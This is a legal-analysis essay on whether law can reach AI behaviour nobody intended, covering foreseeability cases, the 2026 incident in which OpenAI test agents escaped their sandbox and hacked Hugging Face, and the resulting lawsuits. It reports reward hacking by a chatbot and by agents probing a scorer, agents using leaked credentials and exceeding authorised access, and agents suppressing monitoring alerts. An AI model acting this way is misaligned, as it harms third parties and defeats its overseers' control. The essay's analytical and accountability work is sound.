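# Can law prohibit AI behaviour that nobody intended or foresaw?

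## What the law means by intended and foreseeable, and why trained AI systems strain both ideas

An artificial intelligence system can do something that its developer never wrote into it and its user never asked for. If somebody gets hurt or loses money, that person may sue, and a legislature may want to forbid the behaviour before it happens again. Rules about harmful conduct were developed for human beings and depend heavily on what a person intended and could have foreseen. Both responses are therefore difficult when a trained AI system behaves in a way that nobody intended and possibly nobody foresaw.

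Existing law can deal with deliberate misuse, such as a developer building a tool for fraud, because the developer intends the fraud. It is harder to deal with unintended behaviour, meaning something an AI system does that neither its developer nor its user wanted or asked for. Lawyers now apply to it many concepts that judges worked out long before anyone sold AI, in disputes over a paraffin lamp, a parcel of fireworks and a vat of molten cyanide.

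### How a model acquires behaviour that nobody wrote

People wrote the rules for early AI programs, so a program's decision could be traced to a designer's instruction, as Rachum-Twaig explains in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020). Decisions made by machine-learning programs can't be traced this way, because the designers set a goal and repeated trial and adjustment produces the program's method of reaching it.

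A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of adjustable numbers. A training program feeds it text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. After enough rounds, the model reproduces patterns in the text, including some that nobody had noticed. Developers then usually add training on rewards, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and further adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers choose the text and the scoring, but they can't look up what the model will do by reading its code.

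Suppose a shop trains a customer-service chatbot by awarding it a point whenever a customer clicks "problem solved". Some of its early replies happen to tell people that a refund is on the way, and those people click the button and leave. Training reinforces whatever earned the point, so the chatbot starts promising refunds that nobody at the shop has approved. Nothing in the system instructs it to mislead customers, but the score is the same whether the shop has solved the problem or the customer only thinks so. Abungu (2026) argues in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that a developer who trains with rewards gives up the ability to specify how the model will handle every situation.

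That chatbot's refund promises could be called unintended, unforeseen in their details, or unforeseeable in kind, and these are three different claims. The promises were unintended because nobody wanted them, but a shop that had noticed them in testing and launched anyway would still have foreseen them. They were unforeseen in their details because nobody guessed that the chatbot would promise refunds rather than, say, invent delivery dates. Calling them unforeseeable in kind is a much stronger claim. It is hard to believe that no reasonable person in the shop's position could have predicted that a chatbot graded on customers' clicks might tell customers something false. When a developer honestly says "we never expected this", the statement usually establishes little more than that the details came as a surprise.

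### What each kind of rule requires of the defendant's mind

An AI system is not a legal person, so a court has to find a person or company behind it and consider their state of mind.

Many crimes and some civil wrongs have a *mental element*, meaning that the prosecutor or claimant must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness (consciously running a serious risk). This is hard to prove when nobody intended the AI's behaviour. The shop did not intend to deceive anyone, so the case would need evidence that staff had seen the false promises (knowledge), or that they knew of a serious risk and carried on (recklessness).

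*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. The claimant must show what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised, not what the defendant thought. American courts split the claim into five elements: a duty of care, a breach of it, factual causation, proximate cause (a close enough connection between the carelessness and the injury) and the injury itself. Abungu notes that foreseeability comes up under duty, breach and proximate cause. A defendant can therefore argue at three points that the harm was unforeseeable. For breach, lawyers often use a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Omitting a $1,000 safeguard against a one-in-ten chance of a $50,000 loss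 is careless, because the expected loss is $5,000. Lawyers can't apply the formula without an estimate of P, and people disagree about P for new AI systems.

Under *strict liability*, the claimant does not have to prove carelessness or intent. The standard American example is an abnormally dangerous activity, where the defendant is liable for the resulting harm even after taking "the utmost care". Rachum-Twaig points out that courts may still consider whether the harm was foreseeable when deciding whether the activity legally caused it.

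A *product defect* is a failure of a product to be as safe as the law requires. Liability officially depends on the product, not its maker's state of mind. This holds well for manufacturing defects, where one unit departs from its specification. For bad designs and missing warnings, however, the leading American formulation covers only foreseeable risks that a reasonable alternative design or warning could have reduced, so the maker's knowledge matters too. In European law, the development-risk defence similarly protects a producer if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

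Under a *regulatory ban*, a legislature or agency forbids a practice and a public authority enforces the prohibition, with no need for an injured claimant. The ban's wording determines what the authority must prove. Some bans apply only to firms that acted knowingly or for a stated purpose. An effect-based prohibition requires proof only that the system did or caused the forbidden thing, regardless of what anyone meant it to do.

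A *reporting duty* requires a firm to tell an authority when a certain kind of event occurs. It punishes the firm for failing to report the behaviour, not for the behaviour itself, so nobody has to prove that the firm foresaw the event. Disputes are usually about when the firm knew, or had enough information to know, that the event had occurred.

### The lamp, the scales and the cyanide bath

Where foreseeability matters, someone has to decide what must have been foreseeable. Owen (2009) describes it as the kind of harm, from the kind of hazard, to the kind of person the defendant ought to have had in mind. But any event belongs to many kinds, and Owen quotes another writer's complaint that "in one sense everything is foreseeable, in another sense nothing."

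The clearest worked example is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). In November 1958 Post Office workmen in Edinburgh opened a manhole some nine feet deep, put a tent over it, set lighted paraffin lamps around it and went off for their tea. Two boys, aged eight and ten, went exploring. The younger one knocked a lamp into the hole. Paraffin escaped and turned to vapour, the flame ignited it, and the explosion sent fire about thirty feet into the air. The boy fell into the hole and suffered terrible burns. Experts rated this sequence as very improbable, and nobody in the case argued that the workmen should have expected it. The descriptions open to a court run from narrow to broad:

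1. Paraffin vapour from a broken lamp detonated in a manhole. No one could have foreseen that.
2. A lamp exploded. This too was unforeseeable, and the Scottish courts that heard the case first stopped here, so the boy lost.
3. A child playing with an unguarded lamp suffered burns. That was foreseeable, and the House of Lords chose this description, so the boy won.
4. Somebody came to harm at a roadworks. That is always foreseeable, which makes it useless as a test.

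The judges reached the third description by asking which dangers made it wrong for the workmen to leave the site unattended. Those dangers were burns and falls. Lord Guest reasoned that an explosion is only one way a lamp can burn someone, so the explosion was a detail of how an expected kind of harm came about. Lord Reid said it was no defence that a known source of danger had "behaved in an unpredictable way". Lord Jenkins objected that, under the opposite rule, a boy whose clothes caught fire from the lamp would recover damages, while a boy in whose face the same lamp exploded would get nothing.

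American law students learn the contrasting case, the Court of Appeals of New York's *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). As two railway guards helped a man onto a moving train, his parcel fell. It was about fifteen inches long, wrapped in newspaper, and contained fireworks, which exploded. The explosion knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they struck Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a different train. She lost her claim against the railway. Chief Judge Cardozo held that even if the guards had been careless towards the man, they had done no wrong to her, because nothing about a small newspaper parcel suggested danger to a person standing so far away.

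Cardozo's judgment is consistent with *Hughes*, because it expressly leaves room for liability where a force "though known to be destructive, pursues an unexpected path". The lamp in *Hughes* was such a force, whereas the parcel appeared harmless. The claim failed because the guards had no sign of the hazard and no reason to think of the victim, rather than because the harm came about in a strange way. Judge Andrews, dissenting, wanted a duty owed to the world at large, with proximate cause limiting who could recover.

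The way a court describes harm can affect whether it counts as foreseeable. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963), which the English Court of Appeal decided nine months after the Edinburgh case, a workman knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide. A minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned another employee. Everyone accepted that a falling cover might splash someone with hot liquid, so if the right description was "burns from liquid thrown out of the bath", the harm was foreseeable and the injured man should have won. He lost because the eruption came from a chemical change in the cover that nobody had known about, although factories had used such covers for more than twenty years.

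Lord Pearce sat in both cases. In the first, he called the lamp explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable". In the second, he thought it unrealistic to call the eruption a variant of splashing. The distinction can be defended, because everybody knows that lamps burn people, while nobody suspected that the cover was dangerous. Still, a lawyer who read only the two accident reports might struggle to say which claimant had won.

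### Whether a novel path should excuse a developer

When an AI agent (a model that takes actions over many steps with little human direction) causes an injury, a court will have to decide whether the agent is more like the lamp or the cover. Abungu argues for treating it like the lamp, though without using those cases in that way. Abungu imagines a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer's lawyers say that the error came from an interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no one could have anticipated. They may well be right, but Abungu argues that this should not matter, because the developer engineered the unpredictability.

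The argument rests on what Abungu calls abstraction choices. Engineers define a component by its inputs and outputs and leave everything else out of the definition. AI developers could use decision trees or written rules, which people can read and check, but they mostly choose large neural networks, which perform better but which nobody can fully read. They also choose to train with rewards. Abungu argues that a developer who accepted unpredictability in exchange for performance should not be able to plead it as an excuse. Abungu anticipates the objection that every serious company builds systems this way, and answers that American courts have often found an entire industry's custom careless.

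In most American states, judges still consider foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed any duty at all, and many look in detail at the claimant's particular injury, so a case can end before a jury hears it. Abungu proposes that, at this stage, judges treat as foreseeable any personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour at odds with what people intended). A jury would still decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Juries already consider categories of risk when deciding whether a defendant breached a duty. Abungu cites an example from the tort scholar Jonathan Cardi in which two equally drunk friends drive home, and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers. Both were equally negligent because they ran the same range of risks.

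This position is strong because it rules out the excuse that a failure was new. That excuse would otherwise always be available, since every failure of a system with billions of adjustable numbers is new if described in enough detail.

Abungu's proposal is weaker for the many tasks where no readable alternative performs nearly as well as an opaque model. Choosing the opaque model then often amounts to choosing to build the system at all, and liability for that choice begins to look like strict liability. The proposal changes only the duty stage. It leaves proximate cause as it is, and Abungu lists "an unexpected chain of events" among the reasons a claim can fail there. The hospital's developer could therefore make the same argument about unforeseeable interactions to a jury instead. The proposal also covers bodily and psychological injury but not purely financial loss, so it would not help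 the customers still waiting for refunds.

Other lawyers doubt that the old categories are adequate. Karnow (2013), in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, judged negligence and strict liability "likely insufficient" to make the sellers and users of autonomous robots liable. Rachum-Twaig argues that unpredictability is part of what the customer is buying, because designers who could predict every choice a system would make could write those choices down and would not need AI. He concedes that the exact way harm comes about often does not matter: when a self-driving car runs a red light for reasons nobody can explain, the crash is still a foreseeable sort of harm. But a sufficiently capable learning system might cause almost any type of harm, and then the type would be as unpredictable as the way it came about. A court could respond by widening its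 categories until they covered everything, but that would make foreseeability meaningless.

That last point is a good one, and it applies directly to Abungu's proposal. "Personal injury from misuse, malfunction or misalignment" covers nearly every way an agent could hurt someone, so the test would exclude almost no cases at the duty stage. This may not be a disaster, because courts would instead distinguish careful developers from careless ones when deciding breach, where they can look at the testing and safeguards the developer actually used.

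The claim that some harms are unforeseeable by nature is less convincing. Rachum-Twaig's article defines AI as software that acts in ways humans cannot explain or foresee, which assumes much of what the article needs to show. Its examples do not support the claim either. One is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and, to the company's surprise, began posting racist and misogynistic messages in 2016. Offensive output is surely among the first things to expect from a program that learns to talk by imitating strangers online. Other examples are a personal assistant that discloses its owner's secrets and a security robot that locks a family member in the house. By describing these harms in 2020, Rachum-Twaig made it harder for later developers to call them unforeseeable. The stronger version of the claim is a prediction about AI at its "technological peak", and the article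 gives no example of a new kind of harm to support it.

The claim is strongest for systems that keep learning after release. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* argues that a designer cannot foresee what such a system will do without knowing what it will experience once released. This limits how well a developer can predict the system's acts, but it is a weaker excuse for failing to predict kinds of harm, and every published incident weakens it further. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer would now struggle to present an unauthorised break-in by an agent as an unknown danger.

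### Four questions for any rule

Anyone drafting a rule on unintended AI behaviour has to settle four questions. The first is what triggers the rule, which could be a state of mind, a careless act, a defect, an effect, or a failure to report. The second is what must have been foreseeable, and under which description. The third is how anyone would detect a breach when the people misled, like those who used the refund chatbot, left satisfied. The fourth is how to treat a firm that looks for problems in its own system.

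The cyanide bath shows why the last of these matters. After the accident, Imperial Chemical Industries, which had installed similar covers, ran experiments and found that asbestos cement would erupt whenever someone immersed it in liquid above 500 degrees. Until then an employer could truthfully say that nobody knew of the danger, but any factory that heard of the results and kept its covers was running a known risk. A developer who tests a model and finds something alarming is in the same position, because its own files now record the foreseeable harm. A developer who never ran the test can still say that it did not know, and the claimant then has to persuade a court that a reasonable developer would have run it.

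## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion: computer-crime and nuisance law

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's live systems. No OpenAI employee had told them to, and by the company's account none knew it was happening. A legal nonprofit and the state of California have since sued OpenAI, and criminal lawyers have asked whether the company broke the federal hacking law. They all face the same difficulty, which is that legislators wrote hacking laws for people who mean to get into a computer, and apparently nobody at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's systems.

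### From a stray note in May to a break-in in July

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Each agent worked in a test environment meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, because refusals would have obscured how well the models could attack. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of what followed. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered to customers, played a smaller part.

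In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble to training runs in May, when agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store provided only for installing packages. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams noticed both behaviours at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic crashed the store on 4 July. The next day, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline and closed the routes they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

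By 8 July agents had internet access again. On 10 July one of them collected the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which were already exposed on the public web, and shared them with the others. On 11 July agents started running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 servers in all, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face found that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). During the incident the agents also used four customer accounts on four other companies' services, according to OpenAI (2026).

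Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, shut it down and reported it to law enforcement. On 16 July it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents misusing its internal systems. A day later staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

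In its first announcement, OpenAI said its own security team had discovered the activity, but California's attorney general says OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. Each account is partly consistent with the dates. OpenAI did notice its agents misbehaving on its own network, but only six days after they had left Hugging Face's systems, and it needed Hugging Face's evidence to confirm the connection.

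Three researchers from outside the company also investigated the agents' behaviour, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them. About 700 of these agents later joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and mostly looked at 7 to 13 July, so they can't settle what staff should have understood in May or June. They also gave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so their counts are good estimates but not exact.

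Published figures for the attack's length differ, mostly because they count from different starting points. In a later timeline, Hugging Face put the agents' time inside its systems at roughly two and a half days, and California uses the same figure. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which run from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, nearly four and a half days. A law firm's early figure of "under two days" matches neither. Most of the 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

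The agents were trying to pass a test. OpenAI at first thought they were after the answers, but METR's investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer by cheating and kept going only because they had misread how OpenAI would mark it, so the attack gained them nothing.

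### What a prosecutor would have to prove

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, passed in 1986, is the main federal law against hacking. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, considered about two weeks after the announcement how it might apply to OpenAI. They are lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, writing for companies that might end up in the same position. The Act's main clauses separate the defendant's state of mind about getting in from their state of mind about the harm:

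| Clause | Forbidden conduct | State of mind about getting in | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Entering without authorisation and obtaining information | Intent | None required |
| (a)(4) | Entering to further a fraud and obtaining something of value | Knowledge | Intent to defraud |
| (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that damage a computer | Knowledge of the sending (no entry required) | Intent to damage |
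| (a)(5)(B) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage | Intent | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | Entering without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intent | None required |

Cohen and colleagues rest their case on clause (a)(5)(B). They argue that a prosecutor could call OpenAI's conduct reckless disregard of a known risk, because it ran a very capable model on hacking tasks with safeguards deliberately off and some connection to the outside world. It may well have been reckless. But recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage. The prosecutor must first show that the defendant *intentionally* accessed somebody else's computer, and carelessness about whether an agent might do so is not intentional access. Clause (a)(5)(C) requires no state of mind about the damage, but it also requires intentional access.

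A company can commit a federal crime through employees who act within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit, so to prove OpenAI's intent, a prosecutor would normally look for an employee who meant to get into Hugging Face. There seems to have been none. In written reasoning that OpenAI has published, however, one of its agents noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." If a human contractor had typed that and carried on, it would be excellent evidence of intent, and the contractor's employer might be liable as well. But an agent is not a legal person, so the law has no guilty mind to attribute to the company. A court could in principle treat the agent's reasoning as the company's own, but none had ruled on the point when Cohen and colleagues wrote.

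The damage clauses are also hard to apply because the Act defines damage as an impairment of the integrity or availability of data or systems, and copying a file doesn't obviously impair either. A Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune that the agent issued every destructive cloud command in a simulation mode that changes nothing. But agents altered a private code repository, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines they had compromised, so a prosecutor could argue that there was damage. Clause (a)(2) doesn't require damage, because obtaining information is enough.

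Victims can also bring civil claims under section 1030(g), but they have to show a violation of one of the same clauses, so they must prove the same mental elements. The section also rules out any claim for the negligent design of software. That exclusion protects ordinary software companies from hacking suits over buggy products. OpenAI would surely try to rely on it, since the most natural complaint against the company is that it built and tested its agents carelessly.

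In June 2026, a month before the break-in, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to enter computers illegally, including anyone "employing AI agents" to do so. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue first, but it can't remove a statute's requirement that the act be intentional.

### How far the Morris worm case reaches

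Robert Tappan Morris was convicted for damage he never wanted. In November 1988, as a graduate student at Cornell, he released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He wanted to expose weak security, and he designed the program to go unnoticed. Before copying itself to a machine, it checked whether the machine already had a copy. Morris worried that administrators would fake a positive result, so he had the program copy itself one time in seven even when the check found a copy. He badly underestimated how often copies would check the same machine. Duplicates piled up, and computers at universities, military sites and research centres around the country slowed to a halt or crashed.

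The Act at that time punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused losses of $1,000 or more. Morris argued that he had not intended any loss. In *United States v. Morris* (1991) a federal appeal court upheld his conviction, holding that "intentionally" applied to the access and not to the damage. Congress has since rewritten the clause, but (a)(5)(C) still requires intent only for the access.

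Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the worm caused its damage without further direction from its creator, as OpenAI's agents did. A defendant who deliberately sends a program into other people's computers can't object that it did more harm than planned.

The cases differ in what each defendant wanted the program to enter. Morris intended his worm to enter strangers' computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to break into only the practice machines it had set up for the purpose. It matters little that OpenAI's agents chose their own target. Morris did not pick his victims one by one either, and intending to enter strangers' computers in general was enough. If OpenAI had told its agents to attack whatever they could find online, the *Morris* reasoning would fit well, whichever company they hit.

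The lawyers' other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same gap. A federal court in Georgia let a car owner's claim go ahead after a remote software update caused damage that Porsche did not intend, but Porsche had sent the update on purpose. In both *Morris* and *Bowen*, the entry was deliberate and only its result was accidental, whereas no human intended the entry at Hugging Face.

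A prosecutor could close the gap with evidence that employees knew their agents were inside other people's systems and let them continue. According to OpenAI's published account, employees learned this no earlier than 20 July, a week after the agents had left Hugging Face.

### LASST's claim under California's hacking law

The wording of California's computer-crime statute, Penal Code section 502, suits this situation better. It covers a person who "knowingly and without permission accesses *or causes to be accessed*" a computer. A person can cause access to a computer without accessing it themselves, so a plaintiff doesn't have to treat the agents' actions as OpenAI's own.

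Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, used that wording when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant" into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

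Section 502 lets only the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, and LASST is not the company that the agents hacked. LASST therefore relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows a plaintiff to challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. A private plaintiff under that statute must have lost money or property. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST claims to meet this requirement because it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. This argument has some precedent, since in 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. OpenAI will presumably reply that nobody forced LASST to respond.

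Even if LASST gets past that, it must also meet the "knowingly" requirement. It alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". In *Global-Tech*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so missing a warning through haste or confusion doesn't qualify.

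LASST does have some evidence. Its lawyers point to OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' guardrails and to set them tasks that they couldn't solve in the intended way. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, they argue that OpenAI already knew hundreds of its agents were running amok. The events of May to July support part of this. By 5 July people at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet against the rules and take control of an internal service. OpenAI also dates agents' first use of strangers' Hugging Face credentials to May, but it doesn't record that any employee noticed this at the time. Staff who knew that agents could reach the internet may not have known that the agents were getting into somebody else's computer.

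The knowledge was also spread among different people. One team saw the message board in late May, on-call staff saw it again in June, and OpenAI maintains that the leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. Courts have long disagreed about whether a company "knows" something when its employees each know only part of it. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees of the Bank of New England knew. Other courts have been reluctant to find a guilty state of mind by combining pieces of knowledge that are innocent on their own.

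LASST wants an injunction, and its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes it would push the whole industry to change how it develops models. Part of the requested order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. That wording might not help much with the next accident, because if an agent's escape surprised OpenAI, the company would not have knowingly caused the access. The requested ban on unfair business practices could do more, since a judge could apply it to how OpenAI runs its tests.

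### What AB 316 takes away and what it leaves

LASST also invokes Assembly Bill 316, which California wrote with autonomous AI in mind. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The statute's definition of AI covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*), which clearly includes OpenAI's agents.

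The section creates no new liability. A plaintiff still has to prove every part of an existing claim, but the defendant loses one argument against it. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" in her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). It is simple, but lawyers writing on Mondaq call it "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate than "powerful".

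The second half of the section, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still lets a defendant present any other affirmative defence, "including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", and show that other people share the fault. Senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on defences and evidence, according to staff of the California Legislature.

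In broad terms, OpenAI would be barred from arguing in court that it is not responsible because the agents acted on their own. It could still argue that no reasonable developer would have foreseen an attack on an outside company. It could also argue that other firms and users share the blame, because the attack needed previously unknown flaws in those firms' software and credentials that users had left in public.

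The section lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but not that the agents caused it autonomously. The two arguments can look very similar, since "the agents did something nobody could have predicted" and "the agents did it autonomously" might describe the same events. The section forces the defendant to argue about what it knew, what it had tested and what a careful developer would have expected, rather than about the agent. A court can check this argument against the company's records, which gives the change some practical value. The section does not help a plaintiff whose harm really was unforeseeable if the claim depends on foreseeability.

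AB 316 also does little to help LASST with its weakest point, which is proving that OpenAI acted *knowingly*. It helps with "causes to be accessed", because OpenAI can't say that the agents were the only cause. But OpenAI can deny that it acted knowingly without blaming the agents, and nothing in the section clearly stops it from doing so.

### California's suit: nuisance and broken promises

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November 2026, in the same San Francisco court. He chose two laws that can apply even if nobody meant to hack Hugging Face. Neither this case nor LASST's appears to have produced a ruling yet.

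The first is public nuisance, an old body of law that governments have used against smoke, blocked roads and polluted water. A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right shared by a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a judge orders the defendant to fix the problem. Here the alleged nuisance is the way OpenAI develops and tests its models. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that other people shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

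The defendant's state of mind still matters in nuisance law. In 2017 a California appeal court held former lead-paint makers liable for a nuisance, relying on evidence that they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was hazardous. Knowledge of a hazard is much easier to prove than knowledge of a particular attack, and Bonta accordingly alleges that OpenAI tested "models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

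The harder part for Bonta will be showing an interference with the public. The agents did limited damage to one company, and a court may hesitate to treat the risk of future attacks as a present nuisance, so the number of incidents matters a lot. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua adds that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these. "Lost control" could describe anything from a blocked attempt to a full break-in, so the total is hard to interpret without the details, which Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to hand over. He does give some examples, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information.

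OpenAI can also argue that it has already abated the nuisance. It withdrew the research model, removed the software store from its test environments and tightened internet access. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta's response includes OpenAI's later disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

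The second law is again the Unfair Competition Law, but here Bonta makes an argument that is not part of LASST's hacking claim. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. Under this law, California courts don't require proof of intent to deceive, only proof that a statement was likely to mislead people. The agents' behaviour matters only as evidence that the promises were untrue, so a court could decide the claim without asking what an AI system intended or who could have predicted what it did.

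Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, along with restitution and any profits from the practices. The total depends on how a judge counts violations. Eighty losses of control would come to $200,000 per defendant, while 17,600 separate actions against Hugging Face would come to $44 million. Neither sum would be a large expense for a company of OpenAI's size, so the court-ordered changes are the more serious threat.

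### Was the attack "entirely foreseeable"?

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction, while OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented. As with the Edinburgh paraffin lamp, whether it was foreseeable depends largely on how it is described. Nobody could have been expected to predict that several hundred agents would organise themselves through a message board and break into Hugging Face to study a scoring program they had misunderstood. But the broader risk, that agents under test would escape again and use computers without permission, was clearly conceivable by 7 July, when the tests resumed.

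Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's technical report, and OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In its favour, OpenAI did respond on 5 July by closing the route it knew about, and the agents then found a different, previously undiscovered flaw. If this had been the agents' first escape, OpenAI could plausibly compare itself to the factory with the asbestos-cement cover, which had no reason to expect an eruption. The comparison fails because, after May and June, OpenAI knew that the agents were a source of danger, even though they then behaved in a new way.

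In OpenAI's public reply to Bonta, spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The complaint about fairness has some force, since Anthropic reported break-ins by its own models the same month. But the reply is risky as a legal argument, because if every major lab has identified the problem, a reasonable lab should have expected it.

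### Fault in an earlier human decision

Each of these claims is based on a choice someone made before the agents' break-in, and none treats the break-in as a wrong in itself. Cohen and colleagues point to the choice to run a capable hacking model with its safeguards off. LASST adds the choice to set it tasks that it couldn't properly solve. Bonta adds the decisions to continue after warnings and to reassure the public while doing so.

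This avoids the problem that an agent has no legal mind, but some of the earlier decisions are easier to condemn than others. OpenAI switched off safeguards to learn how dangerous its models were before releasing them, which most people would want a developer to find out. A rule that made switching off safeguards the offence would punish the test as well as the accident. The decision to leave a run going on 27 June, after staff had seen agents using an internal service to move around the network, is much harder to defend.

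Any such claim also depends on what the company wrote down. Cohen and colleagues advise firms to document each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered and who approved it, because a careful record can defeat an accusation of recklessness. But if the firm saw the danger and went ahead anyway, the same record can prove that it knew. Much of the case against OpenAI comes from its own monitoring alerts and a report it chose to publish.

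The dates matter for the same reason. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face on 8 May, when one of them first tried and failed to escape, nobody would yet have ignored an alert or decided to resume. A plaintiff could then have blamed little except the decision to train such a model.

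## Pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high without an agreement

Hacking law is hard to apply to OpenAI's agents because nobody intended the break-in. Competition law has a similar gap, but the missing element is an agreement. Two shop owners who fix their prices together commit a crime in the United States. If each instead buys a pricing program, and the two programs arrive at the same high prices by trial and error, the owners have probably done nothing unlawful, although customers pay just as much. The owners also have less reason than OpenAI to stop the behaviour, since they see only higher profits.

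### Why high prices alone are lawful

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts read all three terms as requiring an agreement, which the Supreme Court has described as "a meeting of minds". In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and also "concerted practices", a looser category where firms knowingly cooperate without a formal deal.

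Both laws allow tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high by watching one another. The owners of two petrol stations across the road from each other can do this for years without speaking, because each expects a price cut to start a price war. Judges disapprove, but they don't know what to order the owners to do instead, because a court can hardly tell a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will react.

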